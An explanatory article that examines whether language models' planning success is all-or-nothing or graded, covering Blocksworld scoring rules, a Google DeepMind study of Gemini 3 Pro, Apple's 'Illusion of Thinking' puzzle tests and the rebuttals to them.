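# All-or-nothing success in language-model planning, and what it shows about how models plan

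## What would binary or graded competence look like?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Researchers have written programs called planners to do this since at least the early 1970s. More recently, they have given the same problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) reported that as problems grew harder, a model went straight from perfect plans to failed ones, a "binary shift". People, by contrast, are usually thought to make clumsier plans as problems grow and to improve with practice.

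Here, results are "binary" if nearly all of them are either perfect or failed, and "graded" if they get better or worse by degrees. The same set of results can be both, depending on what one measures.

### A three-block problem

A planning problem consists of a start state, a goal and a set of allowed actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In a valid plan, every action's preconditions hold when it is taken, and the last state meets the goal. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the fewest possible actions.

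The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. The version in Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, has four actions. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put a held block down on the table, unstack a block from another, or stack a held block on another. The hand must be empty before it takes a block. A block must be clear, with nothing on top of it, before the hand can take it or stack another block on it.

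Suppose block C sits on block A, and A and block B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Here are three attempts.

| Step | Optimal plan | Valid plan with wasted moves | Plan with one illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | unstack C from A | unstack C from A |
| 2 | put down C | put down C | put down C |
| 3 | pick up B | pick up A | pick up B |
| 4 | stack B on C | stack A on B | stack B on C |
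| 5 | pick up A | unstack A from B | pick up A |
| 6 | stack A on B | put down A | stack A on C (illegal: C is not clear) |
| 7 | | pick up B | |
| 8 | | stack B on C | |
| 9 | | pick up A | |
| 10 | | stack A on B | |

Any plan needs at least six actions. A and B have to move to reach their places in the tower, and C has to move because it covers A. Each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to release it.

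The ten-action plan tackles the goal one piece at a time in the wrong order. It puts A on B first, then has to undo that because B must go on C. The usual measure of this inefficiency is the optimality gap, which is a valid plan's extra length divided by the optimal length. Here the gap is (10 − 6) / 6, or about 67%.

The last plan matches the optimal one for five steps and then names the wrong block. VAL, a standard program for checking plans (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), accepts a plan only if the whole plan is executable and the final state satisfies the goal, so this one fails. In its simplest form, VAL reports only the failure, although a more verbose setting lists the actions that went wrong. A test that records only pass or fail gives this near miss a zero, the same score as a plan that starts by grabbing A from underneath C, or one that stops after four legal actions with the tower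 unfinished.

Other scoring rules treat the three plans differently. The International Planning Competition, a recurring contest for planners, used two of them in 2023 (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024, *The 2023 International Planning Competition*). One part gave 1 point for an optimal solution and 0 for anything else. Another part, for planners that need not find the shortest plan, divided the cost of a good reference plan by the cost of the planner's best plan.

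| Scoring rule | Optimal plan | Wasted moves | One illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid or not | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimal or not | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference cost divided by plan cost | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

All three rules give the illegal plan no credit. Measuring how close it came requires something like edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. The illegal plan above is one substitution away from the optimal plan. Valmeekam and colleagues used edit distance to compare a model's plans with repaired versions of them. Partial credit of this kind has its own problems, because a robot that followed the illegal plan exactly would still fail, and two valid plans can differ by many edits.

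The optimality gap is undefined for a failed plan, so an average gap describes only the attempts that succeeded. An attempt that went slightly wrong is left out of the average instead of making it worse, which may make a model's plans appear to be either optimal or worthless when some were nearly right.

### Reasoning models and their traces

Many recent language models are reasoning models, which are trained to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In a trace for the three-block problem, a model might list which block sits on which, note that C covers A, try putting A on B first, find that this blocks the next step, and change the order. It would then write its six-line answer.

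Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe one way to train such a model. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Zero a template with reasoning first and the answer second, then trained it with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format, and did not constrain how the model reasoned. A model trained this way could therefore learn to follow a fixed routine, compare alternatives, or do some of each.

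A plan checker scores only the final plan. A model that makes two mistakes in its trace and repairs both gets full marks, while one that makes a single mistake and misses it gets zero. The trace behind an all-or-nothing score may therefore mix correct steps with mistakes.

Outsiders often cannot read the reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, explains that users of its Claude models receive either a summary written by a different model or no reasoning text at all. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with the raw text hidden and summaries available, and Google also provides summaries for its Gemini models. OpenAI and Google tell developers how many reasoning tokens a model used, so the length of the reasoning is easier to find out than its content.

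### Four meanings of "graded"

Binary or graded competence most often refers to how a model's success rate changes as problems get harder. Researchers give the model many problems of increasing size, measured by the number of blocks or the length of the optimal plan, and record the share it solves at each size. If competence is binary, the share stays near 100% up to some size and then falls to almost nothing, whereas if it is graded, the share declines gradually.

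The quality of a model's valid plans is a separate question from how often it finds them. As problems get larger, a model might keep finding valid plans but waste more moves, so that its optimality gap grows. Or all its valid plans might be optimal, even if it rarely finds one.

Graded competence can also appear when a model attempts the same problem many times. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so ten attempts can produce ten different plans. Each attempt passes or fails, but a success rate of 4 out of 10 shows graded competence on that problem.

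People also improve with practice over a series of problems. The nearest equivalent for a language model is less obvious. During training, the model's internal parameters change, and Guo and colleagues saw accuracy rise as training went on. After training, those parameters normally stay fixed. The model can still benefit from worked examples or earlier attempts included in its input, but a new conversation without that text starts from the same point as the last one. Anyone comparing a model's improvement with human practice has to specify whether it happens during training or within a conversation.

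A small invented case shows how the meanings come apart. Models X and Y each attempt problems of five sizes.

| Blocks | X: problems solved | X: average optimality gap | Y: problems solved | Y: average optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 80% | 0% | 100% | 10% |
| 15 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 20 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 25 | 0% | no valid plans | 0% | no valid plans |

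Model X is graded in its success rate and binary in its plan quality, because it solves fewer and fewer problems but every plan that works is optimal. Model Y is the reverse. Its plans get steadily longer, and between 20 and 25 blocks it stops producing valid ones. Someone who tested only 5 and 25 blocks would see both models jump from perfect to failed.

X's 50% score at 15 blocks is also ambiguous, because different patterns of success can produce the same average. Suppose X tried ten problems ten times each and produced 50 valid plans. It may have solved five of the problems every time and the other five never, in which case something about the problems decides the outcome. Or it may have solved every problem on half of its tries, which looks more like chance slips. The table also gives no information about practice, because it does not record the order of the attempts or what X could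 see during each one.

### Recall, learned procedure and search

A model could arrive at the six correct lines in at least three ways.

These problems might have been in the model's training data. The three-block problem above is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in the 1970s to show a weakness in the planners of the time. Its solution appears in textbooks, so a model trained on large amounts of text may recall it, meaning that it reproduces all or most of the solution from training.

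A model might instead apply a learned procedure, a general method acquired in training that it follows step by step on a new problem. Blocksworld has a simple one: put every block on the table, then build the required towers from the bottom up. Under the strict definition in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023), a policy, roughly a rule for which moves to make in each state, solves a class of problems only if it solves every problem in the class. A language model's procedure need not be that reliable, since the model can have a sound method and still make mistakes while following it. Bohnet and colleagues also distinguish two ways of working through a problem. In simulation the model tracks which facts hold after each action, whereas in scripting it issues a fixed sequence such as "unstack all".

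The third possibility is search, which means comparing sequences of actions by their expected results before choosing one. On the three-block problem, a searching model would trace the results of putting A on B first and of putting B on C first until it found that starting with A on B wastes four actions. It would then choose to put B on C first.

The finished plan may not reveal which of these happened. On the three-block problem, the table-first procedure produces the optimal plan without comparing alternatives, but on other problems its plans can be longer than necessary. If A sits on B, C stands alone and the goal is to have A on C, the shortest plan takes two actions, but the procedure takes four because it first puts A on the table. According to *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025), the procedure never needs more than twice the minimum number of steps.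 This bound holds only if the procedure leaves blocks that are already in their final positions where they are. Any plan must move every other block at least once, and the procedure moves each of them at most twice. The excess is usually smaller in practice. *Planning by Rewriting* (2011) cites an average of about 1.22 times the optimal length over the problem sizes it covers.

Finding the shortest plan for an arbitrary Blocksworld problem is much harder. The task is NP-hard, so no method can always do it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But some restricted families of problems are easy. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* shows that a simple search finds optimal plans in polynomial time when the goal is only to clear one block or to place one block on another. Optimal plans are therefore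 better evidence of search on some problems than on others, depending on whether a simple routine would also have found them.

A binary profile also can't show which method a model used, because recall, following a procedure, and search can all produce one. Recall can give a perfect answer to a familiar problem and nothing useful on an unfamiliar one. A procedure may work until the model runs out of room to write. Search can run out of time. *Planning by Rewriting* describes a conventional planner, IPP, that either solved a Blocksworld problem very fast or hit its time limit.

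The differences among the three should show on unfamiliar problems, so telling them apart would help predict what a model will do outside a test. If a model relies on recall, its success should depend on how closely a problem resembles something in its training text. It could fail on a new arrangement of five blocks yet solve a famous puzzle with a much longer solution. A model with a sound procedure should handle new arrangements of any size until it makes a slip or runs out of room, and any unnecessary steps in its plans should be ones the procedure would produce. Obfuscation, which gives the blocks and actions meaningless or unfamiliar names but keeps the structure of the problem, should hurt recall most. It could also hurt a model that has a good procedure but fails to recognise that the disguised problem calls for it.

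Changing the rules distinguishes procedure from search more clearly. Suppose a problem has ten blocks and the table has room for only four stacks. The table-first procedure leads to an illegal move as soon as it requires a fifth stack. A model that searches can look for somewhere else to put the block, perhaps on a stack it will not need until later. The search may take longer and may still fail, but the limit alone does not prevent it from finding a plan.

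## What did the study that reported a binary shift find?

Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied whether language models find the shortest plans or merely workable ones. In April 2026, they published results for one reasoning model, Gemini 3 Pro, on four series of Blocksworld problems. The results for individual problems support a binary shift in two of the series. In the other two, many of the valid plans were longer than necessary.

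### The problems and their shortest plans

Each problem began with several towers of numbered blocks. In three of the four series, the model had to pull certain blocks, the goal blocks, out of their towers and stack them in a given order. In the fourth, it only had to reach one buried block. The model received the rules of Blocksworld, one solved example and the new problem. The facts about the starting position were listed in scrambled order, so "b7 is on b4" could be far from "b4 is on b2", and the model had to work out how the blocks were stacked.

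The series differ in what grows from one problem to the next:

- High Towers has twelve towers and one goal block. The towers grow from about ten blocks to nearly a thousand.
- Harvest has towers of five to eight blocks with one goal block in each. The number of towers grows from 4 to 207.
- Interleaved Harvest has two goal blocks in each tower, and between 2 and 100 towers.
- Grand Challenge increases everything together, from 6 towers with 2 goal blocks to 98 much taller towers with 21.

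The researchers kept the problems simple enough that they could calculate the length of the shortest plan. When no tower holds more than one goal block, it is

C = Σ 2·depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

where n is the number of goal blocks, depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of goal block b, and the sum runs over all the goal blocks. Every covering block has to move at least once, and so does every goal block except the lowest, which can stay where it is. Each move takes two actions.

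One of the study's small examples has three towers. From top to bottom, they are b1, b7, b4, b2; b6, b3; and b5, b8. If the goal is to have b3 on b2, the shortest plan has 10 actions. Moving the three blocks above b2 takes six, moving the one above b3 takes two, and picking up b3 and stacking it on b2 takes two more. The third tower stays as it is.

The formula also gives a procedure for planning. The planner clears the lowest goal block, then works up the new tower, clearing each block and putting it in place. A planner that follows this procedure gets an optimal plan without comparing alternatives, so optimal plans here are only weak evidence of search.

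The formula does not quite fit High Towers. It gives only even numbers for a single goal block, but the optimal lengths the researchers list for that series are all odd. They fit 2·depth + 1, which would be the plan length if the hand had to finish by lifting the goal block. Interleaved Harvest has its own formula because its shortest plans move the upper goal block of each tower straight to its new place on the way down to the lower one.

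### Valid plans and optimal plans

The researchers checked every plan with VAL. They also ran two conventional planners on the same problems, with 60 seconds for each. LAMA looks for any valid plan and gains speed by not guaranteeing the shortest one. The other planner combines A*, a classic search method, with a technique called LM-Cut, and guarantees an optimal plan if it finishes.

| Series | Problems | Gemini: valid plans | Gemini: optimal plans | LAMA: valid plans |
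|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| High Towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Harvest | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Interleaved Harvest | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

In Grand Challenge and High Towers, every valid plan was optimal. In Harvest, five of the 14 valid plans were too long, one of them by 70%. In Interleaved Harvest, most valid plans were too long.

Some claims in the study's main text don't match these counts. Bohnet and colleagues write that when the model succeeds in Harvest, its plan is exactly the optimal length, but the five longer plans contradict this. They also report a success rate of about 58% for both Harvest series, while the counts give 33% for Harvest and 36% for Interleaved Harvest. Their figures for optimal plans, 21% and 10%, match the counts.

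Gemini's success rate fell sharply in the Grand Challenge series and less sharply in the High Towers series. In Grand Challenge, it solved the first 15 problems, whose shortest plans ran up to 422 actions. It failed the next one, solved one that needed 536 actions, and failed the remaining 16. In High Towers, it solved the first eight problems, five of the next eight, and none of the last 32. The middle eight needed between 301 and 619 actions. The researchers call a stretch of mixed results like this a "zone of instability".

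The study lists one plan per problem and reports no repeated attempts. Gemini failed a High Towers problem that needed 455 actions but solved the next one, which needed 479. One attempt at each is not enough to tell whether the outcomes differed because of the problems or by chance.

### How the wasteful plans went wrong

The five overlong Harvest plans had 2, 46, 92, 98 and 188 actions too many. A cautious routine would explain three of these numbers. The shortest plan moves goal blocks directly from their old towers to the new one, while the cautious routine would set them all down on the table before building the new tower. This takes two extra actions for every goal block that did not start at the bottom of its tower. The researchers placed goal blocks at random heights in towers of five to eight blocks, so about 84% of them should start above the bottom. On the problems with 29, 54 and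 59 towers, the cautious routine would then waste about 47, 89 and 98 actions, close to the 46, 92 and 98 that Gemini wasted.

The plan with 188 extra actions, for a problem with 34 towers, was too long for that explanation. But the table-first procedure would have added roughly 170, which is fairly close. These are inferences from the plan lengths alone, and the plans themselves could show something else. The inferences are consistent with *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which found that a slightly newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often followed that procedure in its reasoning on Blocksworld.

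Gemini's plans for Interleaved Harvest show a similar pattern. The first three were optimal. Its plan was 31% too long at 8 towers and 30% too long at 78, the largest problem it solved. Most of the overlong plans in between had a similar gap, although Gemini also found optimal plans for 28 and 72 towers. It looks as if Gemini had an efficient routine and a wasteful one and used the wasteful one most of the time, since the quality of its plans did not decline steadily as the problems grew. Bohnet and colleagues reach a similar view, that the model falls back on a less efficient way of clearing blocks when it cannot treat the towers independently.

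If so, the perfect plans in the other two series may partly reflect the choice of problems. High Towers leaves very little room for a valid plan to be wasteful. To reach one buried block, the model has to remove every block above it, and each removal takes two actions wherever the block ends up. A valid plan is too long only if the model moves some block twice or moves one that was not in the way, such as a block in the wrong tower. The obvious method does neither, so once we know that 13 plans were valid, we learn little more from the fact that all of them were optimal.

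Grand Challenge is better evidence. Setting goal blocks down on the table first would have made many of its plans longer, and Gemini wasted no actions in 16 problems, while LAMA wasted eight on one problem. But the problems Gemini solved there had at most 12 goal blocks, and its Harvest plans were also all optimal for up to 24 goal blocks, with wasted actions first appearing at 29.

### Problems rewritten as graphs

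Bohnet and colleagues also gave Gemini three of the series reworded as problems about a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, to make it harder for the model to rely on what it had learned about Blocksworld in training. Each block became a node, and a link from one node to another meant that the second block sat on the first. The table became a "root node", and the hand became a "transfer node" with room for one link. The four actions became operations such as detaching a node that has no children. A plan for one version translates step by step into a plan for the other.

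Gemini did about as well on the graph version. It solved 14 Grand Challenge problems (against 16 in the ordinary version) and 14 High Towers problems (against 13), all of them optimally. For Harvest, the researchers report 13 valid graph plans, five of them optimal, but their list of 20 problems includes only 12 valid plans, three of them optimal. Seven of the nine overlong plans on that list are two actions too long, the equivalent of one unnecessary move. A binary profile would exclude small losses of quality like these.

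The successes on the graph version were more scattered. Gemini failed the smallest Grand Challenge problem, which needs 22 actions, and solved the largest, which needs 1,284. It also solved several problems in one version that it failed in the other. The researchers suggest that the two versions may use partly separate "reasoning pathways". But Gemini attempted each problem only once, so chance could produce the same pattern.

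They also conclude that the graph version rules out reliance on memorised tricks about stacking. It shows that Gemini can manage without words like "unstack" and "table". But the problem's structure is unchanged, and a model might recognise it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in Blocksworld with random strings.

### Failed plans of the right length

The researchers' phrase "complete failure" fairly describes some of the attempts. Gemini produced no plan for eight Grand Challenge problems, and it wrote 16 actions for a Harvest problem that needed 1,614. But many other failed plans had exactly as many actions as the optimal plan. The following counts cover all the failures in Grand Challenge and those that the researchers list individually for High Towers.

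| Length of the failed plan | Grand Challenge, blocks | Grand Challenge, graph | High Towers, blocks | High Towers, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the optimal plan | 5 | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Two actions too short | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Shorter by more than two | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Too long | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No plan | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All listed failures | 17 | 19 | 20 | 19 |

In total, 40 of these 75 failures had the optimal length. A model that had lost track of the problem would be unlikely to write exactly 1,273 actions when the answer needs 1,273. More likely, the model worked out which blocks had to move and then made a slip, such as taking two blocks in the wrong order or naming the wrong block, as in the illegal plan for the three-block problem. The High Towers plans that are two actions short look like slips too, since leaving out one covering block shortens a plan by two actions.

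A plan of the right length can still contain many mistakes, so the lengths alone do not show how close these attempts came to being valid. Edit distances would help. If most of the plans were one or two changes away from valid, the jump from perfect to failed would come largely from the pass-or-fail scoring, and a small chance of error at each step could explain much of it.

Some of the failed plans were also longer than necessary. In Grand Challenge, Gemini wrote 722 actions for a problem that needed 700, and 918 for one that needed 810. Three of the six listed Harvest failures were also too long. Because the optimality gap excludes failed plans, it makes the quality of Gemini's plans look more uniform than it was.

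### The comparison with conventional planners

Bohnet and colleagues contrast Gemini, whose failures began gradually, with the conventional planners, which hit a "hard wall." LAMA solved no Grand Challenge problems with more than 23 towers and no High Towers problems beyond a height of about 33 blocks. The A* planner solved only one problem, a High Towers problem that needed five actions.

The problem size beyond which a planner fails depends on the time limit, and 60 seconds is short. Corrêa and colleagues gave LAMA 30 minutes per problem on a different set of Blocksworld problems, with up to 477 blocks, and it solved 28 of 45. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35, so the model was ahead there too. LAMA's longest Blocksworld plan had 1,194 actions. Bohnet and colleagues mistakenly credit plans of that length to language models.

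Gemini was not always more efficient than LAMA. The researchers write that it consistently produced shorter plans than LAMA in Interleaved Harvest, but with 8 and 10 towers LAMA's plans were optimal and Gemini's were 26 actions longer than optimal.

General-purpose planners are also a poor guide to how hard these problems are, because they have to work for any set of rules and cannot assume that the towers are independent. A short program written for this family of problems could follow the recipe above and solve even the largest Grand Challenge problem almost at once. Gemini may have outperformed LAMA by using a recipe like this, either learned in training or derived during the task. That would be an achievement, but it would not require searching through an enormous number of possible plans.

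### Forty-seven tokens per step

To find out how Gemini arrived at its plans, the researchers looked at the length of its reasoning. Across all the series, successful attempts used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the optimal plan, so a 100-action problem would take about 4,700 tokens. Failed attempts tended to use more.

Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence of "serial algorithmic simulation". On this hypothesis, the model works through the problem one step at a time, tracks the state in its reasoning trace, and writes a roughly fixed amount of text for each step. It fails when the simulation exceeds some limit on its working memory or on the length of its reasoning.

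They also quote the summary of one trace, for the smallest Grand Challenge problem, where the goal is to put b3 on b16. According to the summary, the model looked up which block was on b3, then which block was on that one, and so on until it had a list of seven. It did the same for b16 and found three. Then it cleared both blocks, put b3 on b16, and checked its list of actions against the starting position. Bohnet and colleagues call this a search algorithm, but the model is searching for the position of a block. The summary does not describe it comparing different plans and choosing the shortest, so the behavior it describes fits a learned procedure better than search as defined here. However, the full trace could contain alternatives that the summary leaves out.

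The steady token count is evidence against the model recalling a finished solution with no working. It is also evidence against the model writing out many alternative plans, because the number of alternatives usually grows much faster than the length of the plan. But it does not distinguish simulation from scripting, since a model that wrote out a fixed script and then read it through once would also use a roughly constant number of tokens per action. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out this kind of repetition.

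More generally, trace length may not reflect how much work a problem requires. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on mazes together with the written-out steps of A* search, so they knew how much work each maze required. On new mazes of the kind used in training, the length of the model's traces roughly followed the amount of work, but on some other kinds of maze the relation disappeared. When they removed the walls, which makes the task trivial, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems and sometimes kept writing until it reached the length limit. This was a small model that had learned to imitate traces, and Gemini may behave differently. But the figure of 47 tokens comes from one narrow family of problems in Blocksworld, a familiar puzzle, and the steady rate there may not carry over to unfamiliar problems.

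A limit on reasoning length also cannot easily explain where the failures began. Corrêa and colleagues report a limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Gemini 3 Pro had the same limit, at 47 tokens per action it would have run out of tokens at about 1,400 actions. Its failures on the ordinary version began at 301 actions in High Towers and at 502 in Grand Challenge. Some failed attempts used far more than 47 tokens per action and may have reached the limit. That could account for the missing and truncated plans, but a model that ran out of tokens would be less likely to then write a complete plan of the right length.

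### The geometric hypothesis

Bohnet and colleagues were puzzled by how the model finds the right facts in the long, scrambled list that describes a large problem. It does so without going through the list item by item in its trace, which simulation did not seem to explain. They suggest that the model's internal representations may also contain something like a map of the towers, with blocks from the same tower close together, so that it could go straight to the right tower.

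The idea comes from research on a simpler puzzle, the path-star graph, which Bachmann and Nagarajan (*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, 2024) devised as a minimal test of looking ahead. Several paths lead out from a central node, and the task is to write down the one that ends at a given goal. The first step is hard because all the paths look alike from the centre, although working backwards from the goal is easy, since only one path leads back. In Blocksworld, the table corresponds to the centre and the towers to the paths. The first action is similarly difficult, because clearing b3 in the example above means starting with the top block of the tower, seven links away.

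Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues found that models can learn a kind of map that makes the first step easy (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025). They trained models on the individual links of a single path-star graph, with up to 50,000 nodes, and on the answers for some of its paths. For the other paths, the models named the correct first node with up to 100% accuracy without writing out any reasoning. The models' representations of nodes on the same path had moved closer together.

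Those models had memorised the graph during training. Each set of towers was new to Gemini and appeared only in its prompt, so Gemini had no training on it from which to build such a map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn against applying conclusions from one setting to the other, and they note that similar models fail even on small graphs when these are given in the prompt. Bohnet and colleagues also mention this restriction.

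Newer results also suggest that a map of this kind would not be enough on its own. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, gave models star-shaped graphs in the prompt and asked for the first node on the way to a target, with no written reasoning allowed. GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested, did better than chance only up to a depth of seven steps, and only with worked examples. Models trained to write out the path back from the target solved graphs that required looking twenty steps ahead. Gemini is a different model, but the tallest tower it cleared in the ordinary version had more than 300 blocks above the goal block, and it is unlikely to have followed a chain that long without writing any of it down.

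Simple lookups may explain the puzzle about the scrambled list. Finding the one block that sits on b34 takes a single lookup, which language models do well. Xu and colleagues left the shallowest graphs out of their analysis because a model can solve them by finding the node listed next to the target. A model that writes down the result of each lookup before starting the next can follow a long chain without a map of the whole tower. Bohnet and colleagues consider the evidence for step-by-step simulation much stronger than the evidence for a map, and say that only access to the model's internal activity could show whether a map also contributes.

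## Does the pattern hold for other puzzles and newer models?

Bohnet and colleagues tested one model on one kind of puzzle. Between June 2025 and October 2026, other researchers tested a range of models on more kinds of puzzles, and their results only partly agree. Several found that success falls steeply once problems are large enough. But only two of these studies measured the length of valid plans, and both found many that were far from optimal.

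### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The most widely discussed of the studies came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four puzzles that can grow without any change to the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover. A larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves.
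- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers face each other in a row with one gap between them. They slide or jump forward until the colours have swapped sides, which takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Their Blocksworld had room for only three stacks, so a model could not solve it by first putting every block on the table.

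"The Illusion of Thinking" tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, along with non-reasoning counterparts of the first two. It analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked each answer move by move and accepted any valid plan, however long.

All the reasoning models showed the same overall pattern. Accuracy declined gradually as a puzzle grew, then dropped to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop came at around seven to nine disks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of attempts with eight disks and almost none with nine. Reasoning models could solve harder puzzles than their non-reasoning counterparts, but they also failed once the puzzles became hard enough.

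This drop looks more sudden than it is because puzzle size is measured in disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the plan, so the shortest solution grows from 127 moves with seven disks to 511 with nine. The drop would look more gradual if the same results were plotted against the number of moves.

Each puzzle has one starting position and one goal at each size, so in the gradual part of the decline, a model solved the same problem on some attempts and failed it on others. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts.

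Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness switched off, so that it always picked the most likely next token. It still collapsed, and on Blocksworld it did so at four blocks, where it had succeeded in 44.1% of attempts with randomness on. They conclude that random sampling is not the main cause of the collapse. But this test also removes the main source of intermediate success rates, because a model that writes the same plan every time can only score 0% or 100% on a single problem.

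The models' reasoning grew longer with the size of the puzzle up to a point, then shrank as they approached collapse, although they were mostly well below their token limits. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a basic limit on how far these models can extend their reasoning. On Blocksworld, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro's failed attempts tended to be longer than its successful ones.

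They then put an algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They find this surprising because carrying out a known method should be easier than finding one. But the models probably already knew the standard method for the Tower of Hanoi. The Checker Jumping algorithm was a search that tries each legal move in turn and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have had to do all the searching. Neither test shows what happens when a model receives a direct method it did not already know.

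### How far the models got before their first mistake

Because the simulator checked every move, Shojaee and colleagues could also record where each failed plan first went wrong. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came 40 to 50 moves into a 255-move solution. With ten disks, it came after about 100 of 1,023 moves. By this measure, the models made substantial progress on problems they almost never solved.

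Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier on a larger puzzle, getting more than 100 moves right with ten disks but failing before move 50 with twelve. If it had followed one routine equally reliably at both sizes, its first mistake should have come at about the same point on average. Shojaee and colleagues take the difference as a sign that models apply their strategies inconsistently.

The contrast between puzzles was larger still. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the three-pair river crossing, which takes 11, often making an error by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that river crossings with more than a few people are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training. That would fit the idea that models recall solutions they have seen. But the Tower of Hanoi also has a simple routine that never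 requires comparing alternatives, and the three-pair crossing has no routine as simple. A model that was good at following procedures but poor at search would show the same contrast.

### Were the failures caused by the tests?

The original version of the Apple study included some river crossings that had no solution and counted them as failures. Six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply that spread widely.

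That reply is otherwise a weak source. Claude Opus, an AI model, wrote most of it. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes an essay in which Lawsen describes it as "obvious satire". Its revised version corrects a mistake in its estimate of how many tokens a solution needs. The objection about the river crossings is still correct. Shojaee and colleagues now restrict that puzzle to five pairs or fewer, but they answer that most of the failures began at three pairs, where a solution exists.

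In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro using only solvable crossings. They used 2 to 100 pairs and boats for two, three or four people, and repeated each crossing ten times. Gemini reliably solved the crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble when the boat held two, whereas the Apple study's models had failed with three pairs and a boat that size. It did worst with a boat for three and four or five pairs, especially five.

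So Gemini's success dipped at middle sizes rather than declining steadily or dropping off at some point. The largest case was easy because the boat held four. One pair can stay with the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time. Every actor is then always with their own agent, so no rule can be broken. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but the plan only repeats two moves. The method does not work with a boat for three, so a model has to find a less obvious sequence. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the dip to the small number of valid solutions in the five-pair case. They also describe crossings with more than five pairs and a boat for three as easier, although by their own rule those have no solution.

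The second objection, from Lawsen, was that models understand the Tower of Hanoi but decline to write out thousands of moves. Lawsen cited one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before that and suggests that models stop earlier than they need to. Shojaee and colleagues respond by pointing to where the first mistake occurred. The plans contained wrong moves within the first fifth or so, whereas a model that merely stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list.

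Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this objection by asking Gemini for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Each answer could be short, but Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks upward. This is good evidence that output length was not the main cause. However, working in stages may add its own difficulty, because the model has to work out from each new position which part of the solution comes next.

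They also had two copies of the model take turns, which made performance worse, with problems starting at four disks. In most trials the two copies failed without making any illegal moves, going back and forth and never finishing.

Lawsen's third objection was that models can solve large cases if they are allowed to answer with a program. In a small number of trials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 were very accurate when asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves. A model may recall a well-known program and still be unable to follow it for 255 moves, so success with the program is little evidence of how the model plans when it has to write out the moves.

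### Abrupt drops on nine tasks

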